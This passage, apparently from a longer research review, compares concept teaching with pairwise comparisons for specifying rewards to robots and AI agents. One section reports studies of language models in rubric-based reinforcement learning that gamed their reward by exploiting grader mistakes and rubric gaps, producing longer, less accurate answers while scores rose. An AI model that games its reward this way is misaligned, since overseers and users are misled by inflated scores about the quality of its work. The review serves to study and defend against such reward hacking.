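"Safe" may mean having side air bags, roll bars or both together, and the bonus for a safe car is between 3 and 5. The worst case for car A is that "safe" means roll bars and the bonus is 5. Car B would then be worth 13 and car A only 10, so A's maximum regret is 3. B and C each have a maximum regret of 7, because if "safe" means air bags and the bonus is 5, A is worth 15 and each of them only 8. The program recommends A because its maximum regret is the lowest.

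Now the program asks whether car B is safe. If the user says yes, "safe" must mean having roll bars, and B is the best car because it is worth at least 11. If the user says no, "safe" means either having air bags or having both features, and A is the best car under both definitions. One answer is enough to choose the car, even though a "no" leaves two possible definitions and neither answer reveals the size of the bonus. Asking whether car A is safe would have been worse, because after a "no" the recommended car could still be worth 2 less than the best one.

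In the researchers' tests, finding the single question that would guarantee the largest cut in minimax regret took about 60 seconds on average, so they preferred a rule that takes half a second. The rule splits the worst-case loss into a part due to the ordinary features and a part due to the concept. In the example, these are 8 − 10 = −2 and 5. If the concept's part is larger, the program asks whether the recommended product, or its worst-case rival, satisfies the concept. Otherwise it asks which of the two the user prefers. A preference is harder to interpret than a label, because the user may prefer B for its ordinary features or because it counts as safe. The program therefore records a different condition on the weights for each possibility.

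Boutilier and colleagues tested the rules on simulated users and random products with 20 yes-or-no features. When the concept depended on at most five features, the fast rule halved the minimax regret in about 12 questions. The user's actual loss fell faster, to about 2 per cent of its starting value within ten questions. The program found the best product after about 30 questions, well before it could prove that this product was the best. With up to ten features in the concept, 100 questions cut the minimax regret to about a sixth. Rules that chose concept questions to identify the exact definition did significantly worse.

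The users were simulated and made no mistakes. The program discards every definition that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer from a real user would permanently remove the true definition. The method also needs a list of features to build definitions from, which an agent that works from pictures doesn't have. The principle still applies to the ladder task. The agent could ask about states on its current best route and the closest alternatives, and not ask about the far corner of the storage area until a route passes through it.

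### How wrong labels spread

Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts and then use them to predict an outcome, so they offer a controlled way to study wrong concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a share of the concept labels before training on the collection of bird photographs.

| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right |
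|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

Average concept accuracy fell by 11 points, while the species predictions became almost useless. About 23 per cent of the concepts accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. At 40 per cent noise, the model was right about these fragile concepts only 40 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in the fragile group.

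Correcting the concepts after training could not repair this, because the wrong labels had also taught the second step the wrong weights. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, a model trained on clean labels named 99.8 per cent of the species correctly, but one trained with 40 per cent noise named only 53.1 per cent. A reward whose weights come from demonstrations faces the same risk if the groundings are poor when the weights are fitted. A training method that favours solutions robust to small disturbances gained four points at 20 per cent noise and one point at 40 per cent.

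Random flips are a crude model of human error. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also flipped labels more often where the original labellers had reported less confidence. They changed the training loss so that the program draws a yes-or-no answer from the model's prediction and corrects the model only when that answer differs from the label. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, the average correction is 0.01 instead of the standard 0.1, so any one wrong label has less influence. With the confidence-based errors, the new loss gave a species accuracy of 79.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for standard training. It did slightly worse than standard training at recognising the concepts on celebrity faces.

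These tests measure predictions on fixed sets of photographs. They probably understate how much the concepts' errors would harm an agent, because a trained agent searches for inputs on which the concepts fail.

### When the person lacks the agent's concept

An agent can also go wrong because it represents a situation with different concepts than a person does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The program normally infers the reward as if the person planned with a correct picture of the world.

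Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery stands in a closed courtyard, and she could reach it through an unlocked building, but she does not know that the building is open. She goes to the fast-food restaurant, and a program that ignores what she knows concludes that she prefers it. The researchers' alternative infers two things at once from the observed path ζ, the reward R and the simplified picture of the world T̃ with which the person plans:

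P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also give a bound on how much worse the agent can do if it ignores T̃. With a discount rate γ and a largest reward R_max per step, the loss is at most γ × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between the real world T and the person's picture T̃. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the multiplier is 90. The mismatch in the bakery example is 2, the largest possible value, so the bound is 180, but no two policies can differ by more than 20 in total reward under these settings. The bound shows that the risk grows quickly with the planning horizon, but in a case like Alice's it is too loose to estimate the loss.

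The simulation is more informative. In small grid mazes, simulated walkers either used gaps in the obstacles or treated the gaps as solid. One walker preferred a pink goal but treated gaps as solid, so it could reach that goal in only one of three mazes. The standard program confidently inferred that the walker preferred the yellow goal. The program that also inferred the walker's picture of the maze identified the preference correctly.

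The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 per cent identified the true preference, and in the other three cases at least 98 per cent did. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint program's (0.97) than with the standard program's (0.76), though each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the gaps, and the researchers gave the joint program the same two possibilities. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such an explanation when they know it is available, but not that a program could discover it.

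In a later position paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that AI systems and people must align their concepts before anyone can align their values. The ladder task supports a weak version of this claim. An observer who did not know that planks can become a ladder would send the agent for the broken ladder, and the agent might infer that the observer likes the storage area. But this need not mean that concept learning must finish before value learning starts. Rane and colleagues' own program infers both together, and in Boutilier and colleagues' tests a partly learned concept was often enough to make the right decision.

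### Agents that exploit errors in the reward

The best evidence that training steers models toward such errors comes from language models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model uses to grade responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A single grader supplied the reward during training, and at regular intervals a panel of three stronger models judged the same responses against the same criteria.

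On the untrained model's medical responses, the weaker of two graders agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of criteria and wrongly accepted about 10 per cent. At each check during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to accept and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 63 to 75 per cent in science training and from 39 to 65 per cent in medical training, so by the end most of the newly earned medical reward came from the grader's mistakes. The model improved on an outside medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

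With a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. The weaker grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two graders failed in much the same ways. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or treated a related topic as a match. These gaps are of the same kind as the missed cells.

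Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, report the same divergence with a different model and pair of judges. On medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then fell. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge known biases, which let them reproduce reward hacking and identify when it began.

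A correct grader does not help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to its untrained version. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges from the same panel who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including some content, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. This is like a user in the ladder task who names the storage area but forgets to mention the flower bed.

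The reference judges in these studies are models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The criteria concern text, so the results are indirect evidence about robots and visual concepts. Still, several groups found the same pattern, which matches the prediction calculated from the missed cells.

### Finding and limiting the errors

The most direct remedy is to have the user label the states that the trained agent visits. Soni and colleagues ask all their questions before they train the agent, so the user never sees where the agent goes once trained. If a gap covers one state in 1,000, it takes 1,000 random queries on average to hit it. An agent that exploits the gap passes through it on every run, so the user can find it by labeling a single run of, say, 20 states. The program can then retrain the classifier and the agent, and repeat the process until the user finds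 no new errors. Each round may only move the agent to another gap, and the agent has to misbehave before the user can catch the error, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

*MetaRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, using the trained model's errors to revise and reweight the criteria during training while keeping the rubric's original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but drop a random 30 to 50 per cent of its criteria at each training step, so that no single loophole raises the reward every time. This reduced the decline in the stronger judge's score but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, instead of 21.5.

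Another remedy is to penalize the agent for uncertainty. The program trains several classifiers from different starting weights, as Li and Silver did to choose questions, and uses their disagreement in the reward. Suppose five classifiers give a state in the storage area 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. If the program multiplies a penalty of 2 by the average, 0.3, the agent loses 0.6 per step, or 1.8 for three steps inside. That is less than the bonus of 2, so the agent goes in. If the program uses the highest output, 0.9, the agent would lose 5.4, so it stays out. For a concept the user wants, the cautious choice is the lowest output.

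*RubricArmor* lists such groups of reward models among the common defences against over-optimisation. This defence fails when all the models share an error. If every positive example shows the agent next to the broken ladder, five classifiers may all wrongly exclude the far corner from the storage area. The classifiers' uncertainty also has to be high when the evidence is poor. In one example, Penaloza and colleagues covered the part of a bird that showed the concept. The standard model confidently predicted that the concept was absent, while theirs predicted 0.53 with its highest uncertainty.

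A named concept also lets the user inspect the reward before the agent trains on it. A program can place the agent in each of the 49 cells and shade those that the classifier marks as storage area. The user would see a gap in the shading at the edge within seconds. A reward model that outputs one number per state gives the user no such picture. However, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, can test for chosen concepts inside reward models for text. It uses examples to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, then measures how the reward changes as more of that direction is added. In one model, agreement with the user steadily raised the reward, while a separate test showed that the model penalised flattery.

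Inspection can only check concepts that someone thought to name. A map of the storage area, for example, won't show that the user also cares about the flower bed. Mahmoud and colleagues found the faults their rubrics had missed only by asking judges to compare whole responses without the rubric.

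## Concept teaching compared with pairwise comparisons of behaviour

Pairwise comparisons can reveal a preference that nobody has put into words, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found faults that their rubrics had missed. But comparisons need many answers. Concept teaching also needs answers, most of them before the concept is useful, so a fair evaluation has to count the answers used by both methods.

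### How many comparisons a behaviour takes

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 comparisons from a person for each. They also trained agents on comparisons answered by a program according to the true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than agents trained directly on that reward. They report that human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task.

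*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that Atari games took over 5,500 comparisons per trained agent, or about four and a half hours of answering at three seconds each. About an hour of feedback was enough for behaviours that had no ready-made reward, such as a backflip. That is 720 to 1,200 answers at the contractors' pace of three to five seconds each.

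*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour from each person, so the average answer carries well under one bit. To address this, the paper combines comparisons with demonstrations.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tries to reduce the feedback needed without adding a second kind of human input. At the start of training an agent acts at random, so clips of its behaviour look alike and are hard for a person to judge. The agent therefore explores first, and the person compares clips only once they show varied and coherent movement. While exploring, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th most similar state it has visited, which pushes it towards unfamiliar states. Whenever the reward model changes, the program also recalculates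 the reward for all of the agent's past experience, so the agent can learn from that experience again. Christiano and colleagues had used training methods that cannot reuse old experience in this way. PEBBLE beat earlier comparison-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

The lowest recent comparison counts come from robots that already have named features. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), people answered ten comparisons per task. The robot had to carry a mug of coffee across a table, and it only needed to learn the weights of eight given features, such as distance from the laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' calibrated features also gave good results from five to ten comparisons, after 100 or 300 preparatory questions. By contrast, the neural network in Christiano and colleagues' experiments had to learn both what mattered and how much.

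### Choosing which pair to show

The number of comparisons needed also depends on which pairs the person is shown. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs for which the predicted probability of preferring one over the other was closest to 50 per cent, which is uncertainty sampling applied to comparisons.

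Robotics researchers now often choose the pair of behaviours with the highest expected information gain, which Laguna and colleagues also used for concept labels. The program calculates it from many sets of feature weights that fit the answers so far.

Suppose a robot knows that its user gives distance from the laptop a weight of 2, and thinks the weight on distance from people is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The user compares two clips in which the robot stays equally far from the laptop, but in clip A it keeps 2 units farther from the person. If the weight is 0, the user picks A half the time, and if it is 2, A scores 4 points higher and the user picks it 98 per cent of the time. On average, the user's answer gives the robot 0.26 bits of information about the weight.

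In another pair, clip A also keeps 2 units farther from the laptop. A then leads by 4 or by 8, and the user almost certainly picks it either way. The answer provides about 0.008 bits of information, roughly 30 times less than for the previous pair. A good pair therefore varies the feature whose weight is uncertain and holds the others constant. But this rule depends on the robot's own beliefs, so a robot that is confident about a wrong weight will not ask about it.

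### Learning attributes from ordered clips

Guan and colleagues ran the most direct test of concept-level feedback against pairwise comparisons. Their concepts are attributes, which are qualities of a stretch of behaviour that vary by degree, such as step size or softness of movement. A builder teaches the attributes once, and each user then asks for more or less of them.

In the teaching stage, the builder supplies clips ordered by how strongly they show each attribute. A neural network f gives every state a number for an attribute α, and the attribute's strength in a clip is the sum over its states:

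strength(clip, α) = Σ f(s, α)

The program fits f with the Bradley-Terry formula, using attribute strength in place of reward, much as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues did with feature traces. One network covers all the attributes and receives either an attribute's index number or a sentence embedding of its description.

A second network turns these scores into a reward. It takes a state and a list of target strengths, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, and should give the highest total reward to behaviour that comes closest to the targets. Training it requires no further human answers:

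1. The program draws three clips at random and uses the scores of one of them as the targets.
2. It measures how far the scores of each of the other two clips are from the targets.
3. It labels the closer clip as preferred, or skips the trio if the distances are nearly equal.
4. It fits the reward network to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the targets are (−1.5, 2.0), a clip that scores (−1.0, 2.0) is 0.5 away and one that scores (−1.5, 0.5) is 1.5 away, so the program labels the first clip as preferred.

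### Asking for more or less

The agent first shows a behaviour in the middle of each attribute's range, and the user says "more" or "less" until satisfied. Suppose softness scores run from −8 to 8. The agent shows a walk with a score of 0, and the user asks for a softer one. The agent raises the lower limit to 0 and tries 4. The user finds this walk too soft, so the agent lowers the upper limit to 4 and tries 2. Each answer halves the remaining range, so three answers are enough to pick out one of eight levels. The user never sees a score, and the reward network has learned from the clips what a natural walk looks like, so the user doesn't have to define one.

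Guan and colleagues also built a version without scores. Its reward network receives a clip, an attribute and a direction, and favours the smallest noticeable change in that direction that leaves the other attributes alone. The builder trains it on pairs of clips that differ by one such step, with random clips as wrong answers. It does not need a fixed list of attributes, so it could in principle cover any number of them. However, the training pairs are harder to collect because someone has to judge what counts as one small step. The user may also need many steps to reach a distant target.

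### The measured comparison

The researchers tested both versions on four simulated skills: changing lanes in a car, lifting an object with an arm, moving like a snake, and walking on two legs. The snake had three attributes (the width of its bends, how much it compresses its body, and speed), and the others had two each. For each skill, they drew 20 target behaviours that were not in the clips. A trial succeeded if the agent reached roughly the right level, out of five to ten, within 500 answers.

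The baseline method learned a separate reward for each target from pairwise comparisons. To strengthen it, the researchers did not train a new policy after each answer, but had the program pick the best behaviour from a large set made with the policies that had produced the clips. They also tried several ways of choosing pairs and tried reusing earlier reward models, and they report only the best result.

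The table shows the share of trials that succeeded and the average number of answers in those trials. For the "more or less" methods, the ranges cover the variants with index numbers and with sentence embeddings.

| Skill | Halving the range | Small steps | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 95–100%, 3.1–4.0 answers | 70–90%, 5.8–7.1 answers | 100%, 162 answers |
| Arm | 100%, 2.5–2.8 answers | 70–80%, 10.8–12.2 answers | 60%, 160 answers |
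| Snake | 80–85%, 4.2–6.4 answers | 55–60%, 4.2–6.5 answers | 5%, no average given |
| Walker | 95–100%, 3.8 answers | 90–95%, 5.2–5.5 answers | 100%, 85 answers |

The averages understate how many answers pairwise comparisons need, because they leave out failed trials, each of which used 500 answers. On the arm, 12 trials succeeded with about 160 answers each and eight failed, so each success took about 490 answers when the failures are included. On the snake, only one of 20 trials succeeded, and the 20 trials together used at least 9,500 answers.

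When the researchers made the targets five to ten times finer, every method got worse. With index numbers, the halving method reached 55 to 80 per cent of the targets in about seven to eight answers. Comparisons reached 5 to 35 per cent, and took 81 to 288 answers when they succeeded. On some skills, the small-steps method succeeded about as rarely as comparisons, but it needed far fewer answers when it did succeed.

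Most failures of both attribute methods occurred at the extremes, such as a very soft or a very reckless walk. The scores remained accurate there, but the reward network was weak because it has to handle almost any combination of targets. In one case, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not make the agent take longer steps. The halving search works only if a higher target always produces more of the attribute, so it got stuck.

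These tests used hand-written measures instead of people to order the clips, answer as the users and decide which trials succeeded. For softness, the measures were the agent's speed and how fast its feet landed. Users who mean something else by "softly" would need to give more answers, or would never get the behaviour they want.

A wrong answer would also do much more harm in a halving search than in a set of 160 comparisons, because a single wrong "more" or "less" can rule out the half of the range that contains the target. If a user gives the wrong direction 5 per cent of the time, all four answers in a typical halving search are right only 81 per cent of the time. The small-steps method doesn't rule out any part of the range, so the user can correct a mistake with the next answer.

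Zhu and colleagues observe that most robotics research on comparisons also uses an error-free program instead of people, because human answers cost too much. Only studies with human answers, such as those of Christiano and colleagues, test the reported numbers of comparisons under real conditions.

### How many users have to share the cost

The three or four answers per user don't include the answers needed to order the clips. The researchers found that about 200 clips, with their orderings, were enough to learn two attributes together. There are 200! possible orders of 200 clips, and each comparison of two clips at best halves the number that remain, so ranking them from scratch takes at least log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 answers for each attribute. A good sorting procedure needs at most about 1,345. Two attributes therefore take about 2,500 answers, or nearly three hours at four seconds each.

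Let C be this one-off cost, p the number of comparisons that one behaviour would take, and a the number of "more or less" answers. Attributes cost less in total once the number of behaviours n is large enough that

n × (p − a) > C

With C = 2,490, the figures in the table give these break-even points:

| Skill | Comparisons saved per behaviour | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 158 | 16 |
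| Arm | 157 | 16 |
| Walker | 81 | 31 |

If failed trials on the arm also count, each success saves about 490 comparisons, and using attributes takes less total feedback from the sixth behaviour onward. For a single user with a single target, comparing behaviours directly takes about 15 to 30 times less feedback.

These are numbers of behaviours, and one household can want several. Someone who wants the robot to walk briskly by day, softly at night and with small steps around a baby uses the same two attributes for all three. The manufacturer can also pay for the ranking before selling the first robot, so each user gives only a few answers.

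The method accepts any set of ordered pairs, so it may not need a complete ranking. Sorting 200 clips into ten groups by strength would take about 660 yes-or-no answers per attribute, a little over half as many as a complete ranking, and would still order most pairs. Guan and colleagues did not test how well training works with such coarse orderings. One feature trace supplies hundreds of ordered pairs for something like distance from a laptop, but softness is a property of a whole movement, so a trace from soft to rough is harder to give.

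Comparisons can also be shared across tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe work that trains a reward model on comparisons from many tasks, so that each new task needs only a few more. A robot maker could use its 2,500 answers this way instead. Users could still not ask for a softer walk in words, but the break-even points above would no longer hold.

The same calculation can't be done for the ladder task, because Soni and colleagues argued that comparisons would take more feedback but did not measure how much. If comparisons there also took 85 to 162 answers per user, the task's 303 labels would be fewer than the total number of comparison answers after two to four users.

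### What labels and comparisons can establish

A label and a comparison can settle different questions, which a simple count of answers ignores. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) work out which questions each can settle. In their theory, a concept is a set of behaviours, such as all the acceptable routes through a maze. In a membership query, the person labels a whole behaviour as inside or outside the set. In a preference query, the person says which of two behaviours is better, or that they are equal or impossible to compare.

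The theory needs a link between the two kinds of answer. Shah and colleagues assume that a person never prefers a behaviour outside the concept to one inside it. Let φ(x) be 1 if behaviour x belongs to the concept and 0 if not, and write x ≼ y if y is at least as good as x. The assumption is then

x ≼ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

Membership queries alone can identify any concept from a finite list. The program takes two concepts that still fit the answers so far, finds a behaviour that belongs to only one of them, and asks about it. Either answer rules out one of the two concepts.

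A pairwise comparison can rule out a possible rule without labels when each option includes a behaviour that the other leaves out. Suppose the user's rule is either "stay out of the storage area" or "stay off the rug", and the program shows one route that crosses only the storage area and one that crosses only the rug. If the user prefers the route across the rug, the rule cannot be "stay off the rug", because the user would then have preferred an unacceptable route to an acceptable one.

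Comparisons cannot show where acceptable behaviour ends. In Shah and colleagues' example, a person prefers shorter paths through a maze and accepts every path up to some maximum length. Comparisons can rank all the paths, but the ranking is equally consistent with every possible maximum, and with accepting all paths or none. Only membership queries, which ask whether a given path is acceptable, can distinguish these possibilities.

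Once the program knows the order, it needs few membership queries. With 15 paths of different lengths, the limit can lie in 16 places, and the program can find it with four queries by halving the possible places each time. If it knew nothing about the order and any set of paths could be the concept, it would have to ask about all 15. Knowing the order therefore saves 11 membership queries, but sorting the 15 paths takes at least 41 comparisons.

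In the experiments, the program needed fewer comparisons to replace each membership query, because it does not sort everything first. It picks one promising membership query and one promising comparison, then chooses between them based on the effort each takes to answer and how many candidate concepts each is likely to eliminate. It also tracks how useful each kind of question has been, so it asks for fewer comparisons if the user keeps calling the behaviours incomparable.

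In one test, a robot already knew that it had to avoid lava tiles and reach a recharging tile, and had to learn that after crossing water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. A standard algorithm needed 11 membership queries and two checks of the finished rule. The new program could use fewer membership queries, but it asked about two extra comparisons (2.03 on average) for each one it avoided, so it asked more questions overall. In the other test, which learned concepts with two adjustable limits, it asked about 2.4 comparisons for each membership query avoided. The two limits could be, for example, how long a passenger will wait and how close to other cars the passenger is willing to drive. A program gave all the answers in both tests, and about one pair in ten was incomparable.

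Replacing labels with comparisons is therefore worthwhile only if a label takes the person more effort than about two comparisons. A label takes less than that when the concept is visible in a single state. Bobu and colleagues' expert labelled a state in 1.2 seconds, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. To judge a whole behaviour, the person has to watch a clip either way, and Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made fewer mistakes when comparing than when labelling. Their method can also detect some mistakes, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and can then drop the conflicting answers or ask again.

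### Where each method has the advantage

Pairwise comparisons are a better choice than concept teaching for a quality that nobody can name, such as what makes a backflip look right. A program is unlikely to find such a concept by itself. Guan and colleagues trained a network to discover attributes in their clips without labels. It grouped clips that looked alike, but missed subtle differences and did not put the behaviours into any meaningful order.

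Comparisons also need less feedback for a one-off behaviour, as the break-even calculation shows, and they can be collected during training. Christiano and colleagues did this, so their clips showed what the agent had most recently learned to do. They report that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. PRESCA lacks this safeguard because it collects its answers before training.

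Teaching concepts has an advantage over comparing clips when the preference concerns something rare. If the agent enters the storage area in 1 per cent of clips, two random clips differ in this respect only about 2 per cent of the time. Of 700 random comparisons, about 14 would give any information about the storage area, and the two clips in each of those pairs would differ in other ways too. Once the agent has a reason to enter the area, more clips will show it there, so the problem is worst before training and for events that stay rare but matter a lot.

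A preference that sets a limit also calls for a concept. A comparison can teach an agent that passing 40 centimetres from a person is better than passing at 20. If the user means "never closer than 50 centimetres", that comparison does not convey the limit, and an agent that can only choose between those two distances should perhaps stop and ask.

Concepts also carry over to other users and tasks, which makes the effort of ranking worthwhile. But users rarely care about only one concept, and someone who can name "close to the laptop" and "cup upright" may still be unable to say how much tilt they would accept for ten more centimetres of distance. Comparisons are good at settling such trade-offs, and a robot that already has the concepts needs few of them.

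### Finding what the demonstrations left out

The robot also has to know which trade-offs are unsettled. Merker and colleagues (May 2026) infer this from demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

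The program calculates how much each feature varies over the demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully varies little. The threshold for little variation differs between features, so the program first simulates demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. For example, the observed variation in laptop distance might be four times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended to it. If ignoring and attending were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person ignored it is 80 per cent.

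The program does this for every possible set of neglected features. Four features have 16 such sets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance from an apple. The robot then names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. It fits the reward using the new demonstrations for the named features and the old ones for the rest.

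After the method beat random requests in simulation, twelve people tested it on a real robot arm. Each person gave three new demonstrations for each of two neglected features, under three conditions. The robot gave no guidance in one condition, first performed the task as it had learned it in another, and named the feature in the third. On a scale where the true rewards of the test trajectories span a range of 1, new demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. They made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) and when it performed the task first (−0.016).

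Most of this advantage came from knowing how to use the demonstrations. Without the separate weighting, even demonstrations given after the explanation made the reward worse (−0.017). With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had trouble with, so the program could not safely assume what they had paid attention to. The explanation did not reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. In this study the explanation always named the right feature, but a robot relying on its own diagnosis would sometimes name the wrong one.

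### Aiming comparisons at the neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The usual approach starts from weights inferred from the demonstrations and chooses pairs by information gain. But if the demonstrator ignored the laptop, these weights are misleading, and the robot uses its first questions to undo the error. The paper's method therefore corrects the robot's prior, its starting beliefs, before the robot asks any questions.

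The program summarises what the demonstrations suggest as a normal distribution over the weights, then changes it separately for three groups of features:

- Well taught: the program keeps the average weights and their spread.
- Neglected: it discards what the demonstrations suggested and treats all weights as equally plausible, within a limit on the overall size of the weights.
- Irrelevant: it sets the average weight to 0 and keeps the spread narrow.

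To set the narrowness for an irrelevant feature, the program asks the language model GPT-5.2 ten times whether the feature matters for the task. The feature's weight gets a precision of c × τ, where c is the share of answers that call the feature irrelevant and τ is the typical precision (one divided by the variance) of the well-taught weights. For example, if τ is 100 (a standard deviation of 0.1) and eight of the ten answers call the feature irrelevant, the precision is 80 and the standard deviation is about 0.11.

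After these changes, nearly all of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule picks pairs that differ in them, as in the earlier example with the laptop and the person. The robot also tells the user which feature to focus on and interprets the answer as if the user ignored all the others.

The researchers simulated two scenes in which a robot arm carried a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. They varied which one or two features the ten demonstrations had neglected, in 20 combinations, and scored the robot by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest after the comparisons. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the new prior beat the usual approach by 13.0 per cent after five comparisons and 11.3 per cent after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a user could expect than the largest gain, 30.8 per cent, which came after four comparisons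 in a single combination. In that case, the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Much of the gain probably came from discarding the misleading weights, because correcting only the irrelevant features helped less. The program can also mistake a well-taught feature for a neglected one, in which case it discards good information and starts from a lower score. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but then the score declined. A user who attends to a single feature gives no information about how to balance it against the others.

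Twelve people then answered 80 comparisons each, ten for every combination of two tasks, with or without the new prior, and with or without explanations. The prior and the explanations both significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about as much as the other on its own, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

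As in many of these studies, the researchers told the participants what the robot should care about. A program gave the demonstrations, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that people can give useful answers to well-aimed questions. The human test did not include identifying the neglected features, which is the step most likely to go wrong in practice.

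The researchers also compared the workload with that of 12 other people, who had guided the arm by hand in Merker and colleagues' study. Making comparisons was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a 100-point scale). The overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly.

Finally, they ran the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat on the counter, the usual approach still carried the knife much closer to the cat than the new one did, even after ten comparisons. The result for the stove was less clear. The robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the edge and still register as far away. More comparisons cannot correct this, because they change only the weight of a feature. The robot would need a better grounding for "near the stove",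 which someone could teach with labels or traces.
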